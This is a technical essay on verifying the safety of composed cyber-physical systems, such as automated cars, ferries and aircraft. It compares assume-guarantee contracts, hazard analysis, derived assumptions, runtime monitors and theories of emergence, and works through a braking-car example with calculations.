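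One way to make such arguments sound is to order the obligations. *TaDA Live* (2019), a method for proving that concurrent programs will finish, sorts obligations into layers. A program may wait only for obligations in a strictly lower layer than any it holds. In the car, the system would have to brake without waiting for the driver, who could then rely on it to brake. Ben-Hafaiedh, Graf and Quinton (2010) give a condition under which circular reasoning is valid for checking refinement between contracts, and try their method on a network protocol.

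Pacti takes a more cautious approach. As its designers described it in 2023, it rejects the composition of two components if each drives the other's inputs and both assumptions depend on those inputs. The driver and the braking system form such a loop. Rejecting the composition is better than returning a wrong answer, but the engineer then has to break the loop by hand, and systems theorists worry most about loops between controllers.

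### Endless assumptions and missing variables

Adding the lead driver removed one assumption but introduced another, that the lane ahead of the lead car is clear. We could write a contract for the truck that blocks that lane, but that contract would have assumptions too, perhaps that the truck's engine keeps running. A system depends on nothing outside it only if its components' guarantees cover all their assumptions, and each new component tends to add another assumption.

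The chain ends either at an assumption that somebody decides to accept or at a component whose contract assumes nothing. A contract without assumptions usually guarantees little. For example, if the lead car's contract assumes nothing about the road, the car may stop instantly, and the following car then needs the 52-meter gap calculated earlier.

Modeling the lead driver as a component can help explain why an assumption about the lead car might fail. The assumption that the lead car brakes no harder than 8 m/s² doesn't identify what could cause harder braking. A model of the driver can add the assumption that the lane ahead of the lead car is clear, which identifies one such cause and which a long-range radar might be able to check. Some assumptions will always remain, but the later ones can be easier to check than the first.

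A variable outside the chosen set V is a more serious problem. In the earlier example of the brake pump that restarts the camera, none of the contracts includes the supply voltage. Two situations that differ only in voltage therefore count as the same behavior, and no calculation with the contracts can distinguish them.

Leaving a variable out of a contract amounts to claiming that it makes no difference. Suppose somebody later adds the voltage to V. Before composing contracts over different variables, Nuzzo and colleagues extend each one to the full set by letting the new variables take any value. The perception contract does not include voltage, so the extended version guarantees a report within 0.2 seconds at every voltage, including zero.

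The algebra made no error here, because the real camera does not implement its contract. A test would have shown this only if it varied the voltage, and an engineer who thought of doing that would already have suspected the power supply. So engineers can use the contract to assign the fault correctly once they know the voltage affects the camera, but the contract does not help them discover this.

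The theory also has a more technical difficulty with combining contracts. Engineers often write several contracts for one component, such as one for timing and another for function, and combine them by conjunction, which accepts any environment that satisfies either assumption. Benveniste and colleagues report in their 2015 slides that when two such contracts have no variables in common, every environment is legal, and they call this treatment unsatisfactory. Incer and colleagues describe a different operation, merging, which requires the environment to satisfy both assumptions.

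### What Pacti computes

Pacti computes compositions, quotients and mergers of contracts, and checks refinement. It states each result using only the inputs and outputs of the combined system, so that an engineer can read it. To do this, it eliminates the internal variables, which usually loses some precision. The result is still correct, but it may assume more about the environment or guarantee less than the exact formula. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), which uses Pacti to trace faults, notes that in the extreme case the result is a contract that permits every behavior, which is valid but useless.

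In one of the tool's demonstrations, a car approaches a crosswalk. The designers had a safety target for the whole car and contracts for its controllers, and they used the quotient to calculate how reliably perception had to recognize pedestrians. The required rate is at least 95.7 percent at 1 unit from the crosswalk and about 70 percent at 5 units. A perception team can test its software against these figures, which it could not do with a requirement like "the car must be safe at crosswalks".

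In another demonstration, composing contracts did not by itself rule out collisions. Five robots move across a grid, and each robot's contract limits it to one cell per step. Pacti merged the five contracts into a description of every joint move the robots could make, including moves that put two robots in the same cell. To prevent collisions, the researchers had to write further contracts that keep each pair of robots at least one cell apart, and the robots then reached their goals without conflict. This safety requirement concerned the relation between robots, and it came from people who already knew that robots can collide.

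The tool also has practical limits. According to *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024), Pacti works with constraints written as linear inequalities. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so our example fits only because we fixed the speed at 25 m/s. Narter and colleagues have since extended Pacti to some requirements about behavior over time. In their experiments, the computation required grew steeply with the number of variables the tool had to eliminate. This makes it difficult to add drivers, trucks and weather, because every signal between two components is one more variable to eliminate.

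### Can contracts be complete?

Some advocates go further than saying that contracts can include the environment, and their claim would settle much of the dispute if it were true. McGeorge and Glomsrud of DNV, which certifies ships and other industrial systems, wrote in 2024 that contract-based design can be combined with an approach that "assures completeness of the contracts including component interaction and emergent behaviour".

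The approach they cite comes from *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification* (Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues, 2024), which concerns a self-driving passenger ferry that has to keep a minimum distance from obstacles. The researchers first map the ferry's surroundings and stakeholders. They then apply the later steps of STPA to the motion planner, which tells the propulsion system where to go. The planner can create a hazard by commanding too high a speed or a wrong heading, or by sending no command. The researchers look for the causes of each of these errors and turn them into contracts. For example, bad data about other boats could lead to a wrong command, so the planner's contract assumes data of an agreed accuracy and the sensing system's contract guarantees it.

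The interactions come from STPA, and the contracts record them. This division of labor is sensible, and it makes STPA findings less likely to be ignored because each one becomes an obligation for a particular component and its supplier. But the contracts cannot be more complete than the hazard analysis behind them.

Glomsrud and colleagues do not show completeness for their own ferry either. They leave its assumptions about the environment to "further iterations". They also say research is ongoing into how to ensure that simulations cover enough of the possible behavior and that the simulator represents the surroundings well enough.

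McGeorge and Glomsrud say in the same 2024 paper that contract-based design gives no insight into how the system behaves, and that subject-matter experts must verify whether the contracts are complete. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025), they state more clearly that a set of contracts is not enough for a risk assessment. Except perhaps for simple components, analysts also need a model of who controls what, such as an STPA control structure, because otherwise "emerging system failures would be very hard to find". Ensuring that the assumptions are complete requires strong knowledge of the actual technology. With these statements, they withdraw most of the earlier claim.

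Contracts can be complete in a narrower sense. Cimatti and Tonetta prove that their conditions for refinement are both necessary and sufficient. If all of OCRA's checks succeed, the contracts of the parts imply the contract of the whole, and if any check fails, there is a real gap. This strong result covers only the variables and contracts in the model.

The 2025 paper also offers a practical way to look for problems outside the model. For each contract, analysts ask whether the guarantee could fail even when every assumption is true. For each link between components, they ask whether the supplier could meet its guarantee and still not provide what the other component needs. Asking how the camera's report could be late while the lead car is in full view might well lead someone to consider the power supply. As with the questions in STPA, the results depend on what the analysts know.

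Contracts also let each company argue for the safety of its own component, an advantage that does not depend on completeness. The DNV team first tried to write a single safety argument for the ferry but gave up because there were too many parts and dependencies, and the companies did not necessarily want to show each other all their details. Contracts can also describe larger systems, for example by requiring a robotaxi both to protect its passengers and to obey a city's rule to stay out of emergency lanes. In the ferry's contracts, the sensing system still assumes that obstacles behave in ways typical of the location, and no component, such as a kayaker, guarantees that they will.

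## The case for deriving assumptions and monitoring them in operation

The third group of researchers would start from the ferry instead of trying to describe the kayaker. They would calculate what must be true of the ferry's surroundings for it to stay safe, and have the ferry check during the voyage that these conditions still hold.

Rushby arrives at this idea through a practical problem with contracts. When two teams develop components for general use, neither knows what the other is building, so the guarantees of one component will match the assumptions of the other only through luck or unusual foresight. Natarajan Shankar proposed writing the assumption as an abstract component that represents an ideal environment, and checking later that the actual neighboring component refines it. The designer still has to guess a suitable ideal environment, and Rushby would rather calculate it.

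### The weakest assumption

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, define the target of this calculation. Let M be the component, P the safety property, and N anything that M might be connected to. The weakest assumption A is the one for which

M combined with N satisfies P if and only if N satisfies A.

The "if" makes A sufficient for safety, and the "only if" means that A excludes no harmless environment.

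For the braking car, A is the condition derived earlier from the quotient. With a gap of 30 meters at 25 m/s, the lead car must travel more than 21.6 meters before stopping. The earlier assumption, that the lead car brakes no harder than 8 m/s², is stronger than necessary because braking at 10 m/s² is also harmless at this gap and speed.

The weakest assumption also doesn't specify what would cause a violation. A stationary truck, a fallen tree and a locked gearbox all violate it by stopping the lead car too soon, so nobody has to list them. This answers part of the systems theorists' objection well. Engineers don't need to foresee strange behavior if it affects the system through a variable they have modeled. The assumption doesn't help with variables they left out, such as the camera's supply voltage.

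An assumption is also weakest only for a particular choice of variables. Păsăreanu and colleagues show that using fewer variables can make the assumption stricter but never weaker, and that sometimes no assumption is sufficient. If we could state assumptions only about the lead car's brake lights, none would rule out a collision with that car, because it can hit a truck before its driver brakes.

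### A self-checking pair

Rushby demonstrates the calculation on a self-checking pair, a common protection against random hardware faults. A distributor copies an input x to two identical processors, which each compute f(x), and a checker compares the answers. The checker passes one answer on if they agree, but if they differ, it raises a fault flag and the pair shuts down. The pair obviously fails if both processors break and give the same wrong answer, and Rushby wanted to know what else could make it fail.

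He allowed the processors and the distributor to produce incorrect outputs, and assumed for simplicity that the checker was perfect. He also added a processor that never fails, purely as a reference for the correct output. He then used a model checker, a program that searches a model's possible behaviors for one that violates a property, to check that the output is correct whenever the fault flag is down.

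Without any assumptions, the model checker returned a counterexample. Rushby added an assumption to exclude it, reran the check, and repeated this until the proof succeeded. He ended up with four assumptions, each excluding one scenario.

| Scenario | Rushby's assessment |
|---|---|
| Both processors are faulty and give the same wrong answer | Improbable, since it takes two faults |
| The distributor sends different wrong inputs to two healthy processors, and their answers agree | A change to the design removes it |
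| The distributor sends the right input to a faulty processor and a wrong input to a healthy one, and their answers agree | Improbable, since it takes two faults |
| The distributor sends the same wrong input to both processors | Users of the pair must consider it further |

In the second scenario, both processors work correctly. Suppose f squares its input and x is 3. If the distributor sends 2 to one processor and −2 to the other, both return 4, and the checker outputs 4 instead of 9.

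The model checker found this scenario because Rushby left f unspecified, so it could be any function. Analysts usually substitute a simple function such as f(x) = x + 1, which always gives different answers for different inputs. The scenario then cannot occur in the model, and the analyst never learns about it. The repair is easy once the problem is known. Each processor also passes its input to the checker, which detects that the inputs differ.

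Each scenario is a hazard, and its negation is an assumption. Rushby therefore calls assumption discovery the dual of hazard analysis. He thinks it could play a similar role in component-based design by helping engineers decide when one component can safely serve as another's environment.

The program searched automatically, but only within the model Rushby had built. It could not find a checker fault, because he had modelled the checker as perfect. He might easily have modelled the distributor as perfect too, since it can be as simple as a solder joint between two wires. He explains in a footnote that a faulty joint could add resistance and lower the voltage, so that one processor reads the weak signal as a 1 while the other reads it as a 0. An analyst who did not know this might have missed three of the four scenarios.

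### Blocking unexpected pathways

Rushby uses a different method, partitioning, to deal with unexpected pathways. On older aircraft, the autopilot and the flight management system ran on separate computers, so a faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system but could not stop it from calculating. Modern aircraft run many functions on shared computers and networks, and partitioning is meant to protect these functions from each other as if they still had separate machines.

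On the network, additional components limit when or how often each function can transmit, so a faulty function cannot use up the capacity the others need. On a processor, a small program called a separation kernel keeps each function out of the others' memory and stops any of them from monopolizing the processor. Engineers list the permitted interactions in a configuration of many megabytes, and the system blocks all others.

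Partitioning works because programs can interact only through resources that somebody built and can guard. Physical parts interact by default, so a brake pump and a camera on the same battery affect each other unless an engineer separates their power supplies. Even perfectly partitioned programs for braking and steering still act on the same tires. Blocking a physical pathway takes a specific measure, such as a second battery or a heat shield, and someone has to think of the pathway first. In the braking car, partitioning would stop a faulty music player from delaying the brake command, but it would not stop the pump from restarting the camera through their shared battery.

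### Assumptions from simulations, networks and contracts

Rushby's method needs a model that a program can analyze logically. In *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020), Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic instead estimate assumptions from simulation runs. They simulate a component on many inputs and label each input good or bad, depending on whether the output meets a requirement. A program then tries logical formulas, shortest first, until one separates the good inputs from the bad accurately enough. Another program searches for an input that satisfies the formula but still produces a bad output. If it finds one, the researchers add it to the bad examples and the process continues.

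In a test on a model of an automatic transmission, the requirement was that the engine stay below 4,500 revolutions per minute and the vehicle below 120 mph. The method took 28 seconds to infer a formula that requires the throttle to stay below about 40.4 during a certain time window. The formula classified 98 percent of 300 test inputs correctly, which is good for a classifier but is not a guarantee. It also allows any throttle value outside that window, probably because of the example inputs rather than how the gearbox behaves.

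The researchers also tested the method on a model whose true assumption they knew, which was that one signal must not drop below zero within 3 seconds of another doing so. The method learned 5 seconds instead of 3 and still scored 100 percent on the test inputs. The researchers suspect that the training inputs included no delays between 3 and 5 seconds. The learned assumption is stricter than necessary, so this error would only cause false alarms. The search for counterexamples is supposed to catch assumptions that are too weak, but it uses a limited number of simulations and can miss one.

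Păsăreanu and colleagues worked with a component that is much harder to specify, a neural network called TaxiNet that interprets camera images. It estimates an aircraft's distance from the taxiway center line and its angle to that line. The aircraft must stay within 8 meters of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it. The researchers left the network out of the model, allowed its estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, and computed the weakest assumption on those estimates under which the aircraft stays safe.

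Some wrong estimates are harmless. A coarse version of the model has three positions and three headings, so there are nine possible estimates. When the aircraft is well to one side of the line and pointing further away from it, three of the nine are acceptable, and two of those three are wrong. The researchers' industrial partner uses such results to work out requirements for the network, which is useful because developers usually train these networks without a specification.

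The researchers also turned the assumption into a runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation whether the assumption still holds. The monitor cannot use the aircraft's true position because only the network's estimates are available. It starts from a known position and uses the estimates to track which commands the controller will give and where they could take the aircraft. The guarantee therefore holds however inaccurate the network's estimates are, but it depends entirely on the model of the aircraft's motion. That model assumes a given command in a given position always has the same effect, which may not be true in a crosswind or on a wet surface.

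When an estimate violates the assumption, the system aborts. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as runs get longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering an abort, the chance of at least one abort is 63 percent after 1,000 steps and over 99 percent after 5,000. A taxiing aircraft can stop when the system aborts, which is not possible in flight.

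Narter and colleagues compute assumptions for contracts written in GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic. A GR(1) contract can include conditions that hold at the start, that always hold, and that become true again and again. To find what a group of components needs from outside, the program eliminates the internal variables. It looks for a condition on the external variables under which the requirement holds whatever values the internal variables take.

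This calculation produced the 20-meter condition in the researchers' emergency-braking example. They tested it on thousands of small random problems and found no condition that was too weak. On the nontrivial problems, however, the computed condition matched the exact answer only 35 percent of the time and was otherwise stricter than necessary.

The braking supervisor in their example also assumes that the road ahead will always become clear again. No monitor can detect a violation of this assumption, because a road that has been blocked for an hour may still clear later. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that engineers cannot directly monitor every property they verify.

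### Assumptions a car can check as it drives

Seshia and colleagues therefore ask from the start for assumptions that the system can check efficiently while it runs, even if these are stronger than the weakest assumption that would suffice. Seshia (2019) formalized this problem in *Introspective Environment Modeling*. Engineers supply a model of the system, a model of its sensors and a specification Φ. They look for an assumption Ψ such that the system satisfies Φ whenever Ψ holds, in any environment consistent with the sensor model. If Φ is going to fail, Ψ must fail early enough for the system to react.

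Ψ refers only to the system's own state, sensor readings and outputs, so it needs no model of how other road users behave. Seshia expects sensors to be easier to model because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments.

However, engineers must then restate the safety property in terms of the sensors. "Never touch any object" becomes "for the next few seconds, never touch any object that the sensors detect". The new property is good enough only if the sensors detect everything that matters, which is again an assumption about the environment.

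In Seshia's example, an automated car drives at 20 m/s past a line of slow cars in the next lane, any of which may pull out. The automated car has a perfect laser scanner and needs 40 meters to brake. Seshia calculates that it can avoid a collision if the nearest slow car moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and the next one at less than 0.5 m/s. Cars beyond the braking distance do not matter. The automated car checks these limits every few milliseconds, and they are the same whether a driver is changing lanes, avoiding a pothole or asleep.

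The sideways speed limits in the example are probably too high. Seshia allows 2 seconds for the stop, which is how long the car takes to cover 40 meters at full speed. Braking evenly to a standstill over that distance takes 4 seconds. If the slow cars must stay out of the lane until the automated car has stopped, the limits should be half as high. A monitor would check the limits it was given, even if they were wrong.

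Seshia would prefer an algorithm to this manual reasoning, and describes one that treats the environment as an opponent in a game. If the opponent can force a violation, the algorithm builds a graph of all the ways to do so. It then finds a set of moves such that every path to a violation includes at least one of them, at least T steps before the violation. The contract assumes that the environment never makes these moves. If it does make one, the driver gets at least T steps of warning.

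Seshia illustrates this with a car that must follow another car on a small grid while a third car can block its view. The program found three moves to watch for, each giving one step of warning. Seshia acknowledges that the method is hard to scale and that its sensor model is highly simplified.

### What a monitor can detect

A monitor can check only the assumptions that somebody has stated or computed, and researchers seldom state them precisely. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Few were in a testable form. The papers often left assumptions about sensing and perception vague, and rarely stated those about neural networks. Engineers are unlikely to state assumptions more carefully in everyday work than researchers do in papers meant to establish guarantees.

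Even a precise assumption may concern something the system cannot observe. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues discuss an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. Its safety proof assumes that the obstacle detector misjudges distances by no more than a fixed amount. The vehicle cannot check this directly because it does not know the true distance, which is why it needs the detector.

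Ruchkin and colleagues want monitors to estimate the probability that each assumption holds. Because a violated assumption does not always mean danger, they also propose analyzing which assumptions matter in each situation, using a method modeled on hazard analysis. If the vehicle has detected no obstacle, for example, errors in the distance to an obstacle don't matter, but a missed obstacle does. Their published formula reverses the condition for missed obstacles, including them only when the vehicle has already detected an obstacle.

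Some newer systems have no explicit variable for distance or speed, because they work directly with representations learned by a neural network. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calls it an open challenge to write formal specifications for such systems.

### Time to reach a safe state

Rushby writes that monitors only make failures rarer or less severe, for example by turning a malfunction into a clean shutdown. This is most valuable where other layers of the system can take over. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that every monitored condition needs a specified response and a deadline, because detecting a problem does not help once it is too late to intervene safely. Engineers also have to plan for failures of the monitor itself, such as outdated data, wrong thresholds or too many alerts.

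A simulation in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016) shows how much timing matters. The delivery robot assumed that obstacles move at no more than 0.2 m/s, and it braked when it observed a violation within a certain radius. Monitoring kept the robot safe in more situations than the original proof covered, but the robot still hit obstacles that were too fast. When the radius was too small, it also hit obstacles that stayed within the limit.

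For the braking car, we can calculate the deadline. Both cars are again traveling at 25 m/s, 30 meters apart on a dry road, when the lead car hits a stationary truck and stops within 2 meters. Suppose a monitor checks that the lead car brakes no harder than 8 m/s². Suppose also that it detects the violation instantly and applies the brakes with no delay. The following car has 32 meters and needs 39.1, so it hits the lead car at

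√(25² − 2 × 8 × 32) ≈ 10.6 m/s,

or 38 km/h. With the usual half-second delay, the speed at impact is 64 km/h. No monitor on this assumption can prevent the crash, although an early response makes it much less severe.

The system has to monitor something that fails sooner, such as the assumption that the lane ahead of the lead car is clear. With the half-second delay, the following car needs 51.6 meters to stop. It has 32 meters plus the lead car's remaining distance to the truck. If the lead driver does not brake, the warning must come when the lead car is at least 19.6 meters from the truck, or about 0.8 seconds before impact. On a damp road that allows braking at only 5 m/s², the following car needs 75 meters, and the warning must come 1.7 seconds before impact.

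A long-range radar might detect the truck in time, but a car often cannot measure the road's grip until it brakes hard. The deadline for checking one assumption therefore depends on another that the car may be unable to check beforehand. Seshia puts the typical braking distance from 20 m/s at 24 to 48 meters, depending on the road surface.

An engineer could set the monitor's threshold for the worst road, but false alarms would then make the car brake hard more often when there was no need, which is phantom braking. Hard braking is a safe fallback only if nobody is close behind. Handing control to the driver avoids the sudden stop, but a driver who needs 2 seconds to respond travels 50 meters first. The engineer therefore needs information about the truck behind as well as the car in front to choose the threshold.

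## Whether an emergent hazard is relative to a model

The camera restart caused by the brake pump is an emergent hazard only while the car's model leaves out the power supply. Suppose an engineer adds a 12-volt battery to the model, with a resistance of 0.05 ohms including the wiring. The pump draws 80 amperes, so the voltage drops by 80 × 0.05 = 4 volts, to 8. The camera needs 9 volts, so it restarts. The engineer can now predict the hazard from the parts, although the car has not changed.

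Cases like this suggest that emergence is a gap in somebody's knowledge rather than a feature of the system. If so, contracts could in principle capture any hazard, because some better model would always predict it, but engineers have to work with the model they have before the accident.

### Emergence as ignorance

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, John Stuart Mill argued in 1843 that we cannot work out how living things behave by adding up the influences of their elements. He thought further laws applied to them, on top of the basic laws of physics.

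In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that whether a property of a whole is emergent depends on the theory we use, how we divide the whole into parts, and which attributes of those parts we consider. The property is emergent if the theory does not let us deduce it from those attributes. For example, the volume of a brick wall follows from the volumes of its bricks but not from the volumes of its molecules. The combined voltage of several batteries does not follow from the voltage of each one unless we also know how they are connected.

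The camera's restart was emergent relative to contracts that described only signals. To predict it, the engineer added two attributes (the current the pump draws and the voltage the camera needs), a relation (the shared battery) and a law (Ohm's law). The prediction fails if any of these is missing.

Hempel and Oppenheim did not allow a component's attributes to include how it behaves in a particular combination. If a camera's attributes could include "restarts when combined with this pump in this car", nothing would ever be emergent. After an accident, an engineer can easily write such a sentence into a contract, but can't use it to predict anything about the next pump.

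In his slides on emergent misbehavior, Rushby takes a similar view of engineered systems and uses traffic jams as an example. If we model each car as driving at its own preferred speed, jams look emergent. If we add the rule that faster cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake slower ones and have to brake, the model predicts jams. More sophisticated models also predict phantom jams, waves of slow traffic with no obstruction ahead. Rushby concludes that qualities are emergent only until we learn to explain them, but traffic jams occurred long before anyone wrote the overtaking rule.

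### Consequences that nobody has computed

A hazard can go unnoticed even when the model is complete. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defends a notion of emergence that allows for this. A property is weakly emergent if we can derive it from the facts about the parts, but only by simulation. *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (Bedau) illustrates the idea with cellular automata, grids of cells that change state according to simple rules about their neighbors. The rules are quick to learn, but finding out what a pattern looks like after 1,000 steps may require running all 1,000.

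Rushby suspects that weak emergence is just another name for behavior that current theories do not explain. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports a related objection from Wilson, who argues that the concept describes our knowledge, although Bedau meant it to describe the world. The dispute changes little for an engineer, because someone has to do the computation to reveal the hazard whether a shortcut is impossible or merely undiscovered.

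For example, cars drive in a long line, and each driver brakes 10 percent harder than the driver in front. If the first car brakes gently, at 2 m/s², the 15th has to brake at 7.6 m/s² and the 16th at 8.4, which is more than the 8 m/s² its brakes can deliver. The description of one driver contains everything needed to predict this, but nobody would notice it by studying pairs of neighboring cars, because each pair looks harmless.

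Some philosophers defend a stronger kind of emergence, in which the whole has properties that we could not derive however much we knew about the parts. Kim (2009) finds "a possibly damaging incoherence" in one version of this idea. Systems theorists do not need this stronger kind. Investigators explained the Moscow landing and the disabled cars on the ferries entirely in terms of parts and their connections. If a hazard were emergent in the stronger sense, it would be as hard to find with STPA as with contracts, because a control structure is also a description of parts and connections.

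### Sorting accidents by what the model lacked

Rushby lists unanticipated interactions and missing requirements, the latter of which he calls unanticipated requirements. A useful addition to his list is unforeseen consequences of what the model already contains, such as the 16th car.

To classify an accident, we can take the model and the requirements as they stood the day before it and ask two questions.

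| Did the model allow these events? | Did a stated requirement forbid them? | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Unforeseen consequence |
| No | Yes | Unanticipated interaction |
| Yes | No | Unanticipated requirement |
| No | No | Both an unanticipated interaction and an unanticipated requirement |

The hidden 20-meter condition that Narter and colleagues found was an unforeseen consequence, so a program could discover it. The lead car that stops instantly when it hits a truck is an unanticipated interaction if the model limits how hard lead cars brake. Phantom braking is an unanticipated requirement if the model includes the truck behind.

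The type determines which remedy can work. More computing power helps with unforeseen consequences but not with the other two types, because a verifier takes the model and the requirements as given.

Rushby describes unanticipated interactions with a schema. Engineers verify that components A and B together ensure a property P, and that A and C together ensure Q. When they connect all three, P fails:

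A ‖ B ⊢ P and A ‖ C ⊢ Q, but A ‖ B ‖ C ⊬ P

Let A be the battery, B the camera and C the pump. The camera draws 1 ampere, so on its own it leaves the battery at 11.95 volts and keeps running (P). The pump on its own pulls the battery down to 8 volts, which is enough because it needs only 7 (Q). With both connected, the voltage falls to 7.95. The pump still works, but the camera restarts.

P no longer holds once we add the pump, even though connecting another component in the contract algebra described earlier can only remove behaviors, and so should preserve whatever is true of the battery and the camera. P fails because its proof assumed that nothing else could draw current from the battery. If the model had allowed for other loads, the proof would have failed without a limit on the total current. According to Rushby, interactions of this kind are the reason the US Federal Aviation Administration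 certifies only complete airplanes and engines.

Rushby's examples also include the 2002 collision of two aircraft near Überlingen in Germany. The collision-avoidance units on board told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who was also trying to separate the aircraft, told the first crew to descend. That crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided. Either the units or the controller could have separated the aircraft alone.

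*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a similar-looking result about AI agents. Two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability separately may reach it together if it requires a combination of abilities that neither has alone. For example, if one agent can read a customer database and another can send email, together they can leak customers' data. However, this hazard is an unforeseen consequence, because all the abilities are already in the model. A program with the full list of abilities could search for dangerous combinations, but it could not find the battery hazard this way if nobody had listed the current.

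### The remainder in a safety goal

Engineers who divide a safety goal among components may want to know how much of the goal the parts fail to cover. Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, give mathematical definitions of emergent and composable behavior and identify cases in which a partial division is possible. As Rushby describes their approach, they look for local goals g₁ to gₙ that together are equivalent to the system goal S, and add an unknown element X for whatever is missing:

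S ⇔ g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ ∧ X

The engineers then try to make X as small as possible.

For the braking car, S might be that the car does not hit the one in front. The local goals are that the brake command goes out within 0.5 seconds and that the car stops within 39.1 meters after the command. X then includes the condition calculated earlier, that the gap plus the lead car's stopping distance must exceed 51.6 meters. If S is that the car has no collision of any kind, X also includes the distance to the truck behind, and possibly conditions that nobody has thought of.

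The equivalence is stricter than safety requires, because it is enough for the local goals and X together to imply S. A car that misses the 0.5-second deadline can still avoid a crash if the gap is long, so S can be true when a local goal is false.

Rushby objects that the approach rests on an "impoverished view" of how local goals combine when components interact. A plain conjunction treats each goal as something a component achieves by itself. The two automated cars driving side by side each stay in lane only if the other has done so, and a contract can express that dependence. This is a good reason to prefer contracts to a list of local goals, but X remains, just as composing the braking car's contracts left the 51.6-meter condition for somebody else to satisfy.

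Engineers can detect X without knowing which conditions it contains. In Black and Koopman's vehicle test, whenever the system monitor reported a violation and no subsystem monitor did, some condition in X had failed. This method works only for system goals that someone has written down. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) compares local specifications with the true specification of the whole system. The true specification also covers unstated requirements, but it is not available to a monitor.

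### When a model is large enough

In *Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?*, Damm and Finkbeiner propose a criterion for when engineers can stop adding environment variables to a model. They call the set of these variables the model's perimeter.

Their example is a driver-assistance system whose first priority is to stay safe and whose second is to avoid braking. An obstacle triggers a warning, and braking then keeps the car safe unless a tire fails. They compare three strategies: never brake, brake only after a warning, and always brake. None guarantees safety, because a tire can fail at the wrong moment, so an ordinary verifier would reject all three.

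Damm and Finkbeiner instead compare how the strategies do under the same sequence of disturbances. Always braking does worse because it brakes when there is no danger. The simplest model has no lanes, so it can't be used to choose between the other two strategies. The obstacle might be in the next lane, which would make braking unnecessary. Once the model includes lanes, a warning always means an obstacle in the car's own lane. Braking after a warning is then at least as good as the alternatives whatever happens. They call this "remorsefree dominance", since the system would never have reason in hindsight to prefer another strategy.

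They define a world model as optimal, for given objectives and sensors, if some dominant strategy stays dominant in every refinement of the model. The model with lanes is optimal, so adding the obstacle's color or the time of day would not change which strategy is best. An algorithm can check whether a model is optimal by building an automaton that accepts only strategies that stay dominant in every refinement, then testing whether it accepts any.

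However, a refinement can only contain behavior that the original model already allowed. The model with lanes allows a tire to fail. If its designers had assumed that braking always works, no refinement would include a tire failure, and the algorithm could still classify the model as optimal. Engineers can therefore use the criterion to check whether more detail would help with uncertainty they have included in the model, but not to discover that one of their assumptions is false.

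The objectives are also fixed. If somebody adds the goal of not being hit from behind, braking after every warning may no longer be the best strategy, and the model may need to include the truck behind the car. Damm and Finkbeiner regard a complete model as "of philosophical interest only" and do not claim to solve these problems.

### Hindsight and foresight

If emergence is relative to a model, every emergent hazard has an explanation that somebody could find. Systems theorists can accept this and reply that people usually find it after the accident.

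Hempel and Oppenheim thought science could predict some phenomena before anyone observed them. They rejected the idea of absolute emergence partly because it discourages research, and they noted that Mendeleev predicted the element germanium and several of its properties in 1871, 15 years before its discovery. But Mendeleev could extend a regular pattern in the known elements. Ohm's law lets engineers make similar predictions once they think of the battery, but they have no comparable law for listing everything that might happen to a parked rental car.

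*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a consensus paper by an engineering working group, calls it "inherently impossible" to model unknown aspects of the environment. It also says that engineers still need methods for detecting when a model no longer matches the system or its surroundings. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* describes situations in which the system's underlying dynamics change without a corresponding shift in the data, so detectors that rely on unusual data are poorly suited to finding them.

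Engineers can at least keep track of the known gaps in their knowledge. Rushby describes a proposal by Vinerbi, Bondavalli and Lollini to rate ignorance as low, medium or high during requirements engineering, and to calculate how it spreads as requirements combine. A team could then replace a poorly understood component with a simpler one. But a team that has never thought about the supply voltage would probably rate its ignorance of the camera as low.

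A better reply to the systems theorists is that foresight can be measured. One way is to freeze a model on a set date and use the table above to classify every later accident. The blind tests of STPA that Leveson and Thomas report are similar. Another is to estimate how likely the next event is to be of a kind nobody has recorded.

### Estimating the chance of a surprise

The classic method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the probability that the next observation belongs to a new kind:

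probability of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

Suppose a test fleet has recorded 2,000 cases of unexpected hard braking, and engineers have sorted them by cause into 60 kinds, 24 of which occurred only once. The estimate is 24/2,000 = 1.2 percent, so about one in 83 future cases should have a cause not yet on the list. If a car brakes unexpectedly once every 1,000 km, the fleet should meet a new cause after about 83,000 km.

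Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, interprets the formula as leaving out one observation at a time. If we remove one case from the record and treat it as the next to arrive, it is a surprise only if its kind appears nowhere else in the record, which is true of 24 of the 2,000 cases.

The estimate assumes that observations are independent and always come from the same distribution. Neither assumption holds in traffic. A snowstorm produces many related cases in one afternoon, and a new city or a new type of scooter brings causes that the old record could not contain. A software update also changes the distribution.

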